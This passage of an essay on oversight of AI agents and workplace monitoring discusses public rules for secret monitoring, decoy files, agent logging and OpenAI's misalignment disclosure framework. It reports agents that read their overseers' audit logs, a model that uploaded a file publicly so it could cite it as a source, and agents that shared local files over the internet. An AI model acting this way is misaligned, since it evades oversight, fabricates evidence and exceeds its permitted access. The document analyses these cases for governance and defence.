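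Only the person at the Mac can see the symbol. Early testers complained that they could not hide it, even for window managers that control other apps all day. Apple is probably right to keep it visible, because an agent that can operate the settings might otherwise hide it, though people tend to stop noticing a warning that is always there.

### Public rules for secret monitoring

Visible symbols and advance notice can't be used for observation that would fail if the observed party knew about it. Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) discusses this problem for democratic governments. Citizens can't hold officials to account for a policy they don't know about, but some policies they would want would fail if made public.

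Thompson considers two partial solutions. Officials can reveal the policy later, or the public can debate that kind of policy in general terms without the details of a case. For example, the police can announce that they use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates. He thinks the public should debate whether secrecy is justified, so the rules that allow secrecy must be public even when a particular case stays secret.

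Intrusion detection and decoys both fit this argument well. A decoy is a server, file or account with no real use, so anyone who opens it probably should not be there. The hospital might plant a patient record for an invented celebrity, which would work only if nobody could tell it from a real one. To detect the agent in variant D, the audit group could also put a false log among its real ones and have the server report any access. An alert would show that the agent reads audit logs but not why, since an agent searching every log for error messages would open the decoy too.

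The hospital could publish five rules for such methods. The periods below are only examples.

| Rule | What the hospital publishes | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It uses agents and decoys only to find intruders and stolen accounts | Which patterns raise an alert and which files are decoys |
| Prior authorisation | Who must approve a search of one person's messages, and on what grounds | Whose messages are under investigation |
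| Time limit | A search ends after 30 days unless the same person renews it | When a current search began |
| Later notice | The hospital tells the person within 90 days of the end | Details that would expose another search |
| Independent review | The reviewer's name, and yearly totals of searches, renewals and breaches | The individual files, which the reviewer can read |

Variant C fails the first rule because the hospital would have to announce that it searches messages for people who want to leave. Its managers presumably kept the list secret to avoid an argument about this. But variant C might pass if the hospital described its purpose as "protecting the organisation's interests", so the stated purpose has to be narrow enough that a reviewer could say a search falls outside it.

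Prior authorisation must be adapted for agents, because an agent can run searches faster than a person can approve them. The hospital could let the agent follow an alert through connection records by itself but require a person's approval before it opens a named employee's messages. Software has to enforce that boundary, since an instruction alone would depend on how the agent interpreted it.

The rule requiring later notice is the easiest to evade, because a security team can nearly always say that its investigation isn't over, so the reviewer should decide on any delay. Later notice also doesn't fit variant B, where the reading never ends. There, the hospital could tell all staff in advance that an agent reads their messages, and tell individuals afterwards if an analyst has read theirs. For all of this, reviewers would need the original records and a random sample of what the agent withheld.

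The hospital's staff can't vote out its managers the way the citizens Thompson describes can vote out officials. So published rules will protect the staff less, unless their representatives can challenge the rules or a regulator can enforce them.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Security teams may object that even general rules help an intruder. Suppose five of the hospital's 100 servers are decoys, and an intruder opens 20 servers at random. The chance of opening at least one decoy is

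1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%.

If the hospital published which five servers were decoys, the intruder could avoid them all. If it announced only that decoys exist, the chance of detection would stay at 68% as long as the intruder behaved as before. But a warned intruder may be more careful and open only five servers. The chance of detection then falls to 23%, but the intruder also sees a quarter as many servers. This helps the hospital if the intruder needs to explore, and hurts it if the first server holds all the patient records.

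So the objection has some force even against general disclosure, and more against disclosing details. If the hospital says that 20 failed logins in a minute trigger an alert, an intruder will try 19. The hospital should therefore share thresholds only with the reviewer. Retention periods are harder to handle. An intruder who knows that the hospital deletes its logs after 90 days can wait for the evidence to disappear, but a European hospital has to tell people how long it keeps their data. It would therefore need to examine the logs thoroughly before deleting them.

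None of this justifies hiding the purpose of the monitoring, the reviewer's name or the yearly totals, which would probably be of no use to an intruder.

### Logging agents without watching their users

Logs can expose an agent's users, much as monitoring can. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people because agents' activity passes through a few companies. They also warn that a government or company could abuse this access.

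They suggest limiting how detailed the records are and how many each party can see. An overseer might receive only totals, records without names, or identifiable records after showing a compelling need. For instance, the US regulator of commodity trading collects identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold.

The hospital could log which agent opened which file, when, and where it sent the results, without recording the text. This would show that the agent in variant D had opened the audit logs, and that the one in variant C was sending something to the managers every week. To find out what the agent had sent, an auditor could ask the reviewer to release that one report. Even this log is sensitive, since a file name like "oncology appointment" reveals a lot about the file's owner. The log would also be little help in finding out why an agent had misread a message.

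Identifiers also have drawbacks for users. A permanent identifier for each agent would help a website's owner trace harm to its source, but would also let websites follow one user's agent from visit to visit. A signature that names only the company avoids this tracking. Chan also worries that services might refuse agents from companies they have not approved, which could leave users with agents that don't serve their interests. Someone who runs an agent at home, perhaps to keep documents away from large companies, might then be unable to use it on much of the web.

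### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 5 September 2026, the day after researchers published their findings about the wiki, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It had not reported the wiki episode because it regarded misalignment mainly as a research question and did not consider the activity a security incident. OpenAI published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

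Any employee can now flag a possible case. Investigators then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days;
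- complex cases, which have no fixed timetable.

In one of the first six cases, from October 2025, a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that file as its source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in another case, from April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through the public internet. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months, so it either discovered the October case late or described the period loosely.

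Early disclosures have been fairly fast. On 20 October, OpenAI reported the weakened monitoring of 3 and 6 October, 12 and 10 business days after the events, which would meet the second target. But that target is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases are worth publishing. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said its first reports were not a comprehensive account of known cases. It had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public.

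The framework also depends on someone noticing a case. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. That might well include an agent that reads its overseers' logs unasked, but an employee would have to discover this before anyone could flag it.

No industry standard exists yet, and OpenAI calls the framework a first step towards one. In September, it still planned to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and was working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

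The timetable helps observed parties least, because cases that may require notifying a third party fall under the track without a deadline. Europe's GDPR handles a similar problem by requiring organisations to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, and letting them send the details later. Under a comparable deadline, OpenAI would have had to warn the Australian government in mid-August, about four weeks before it did, even if it could not yet explain what its agent had been doing.
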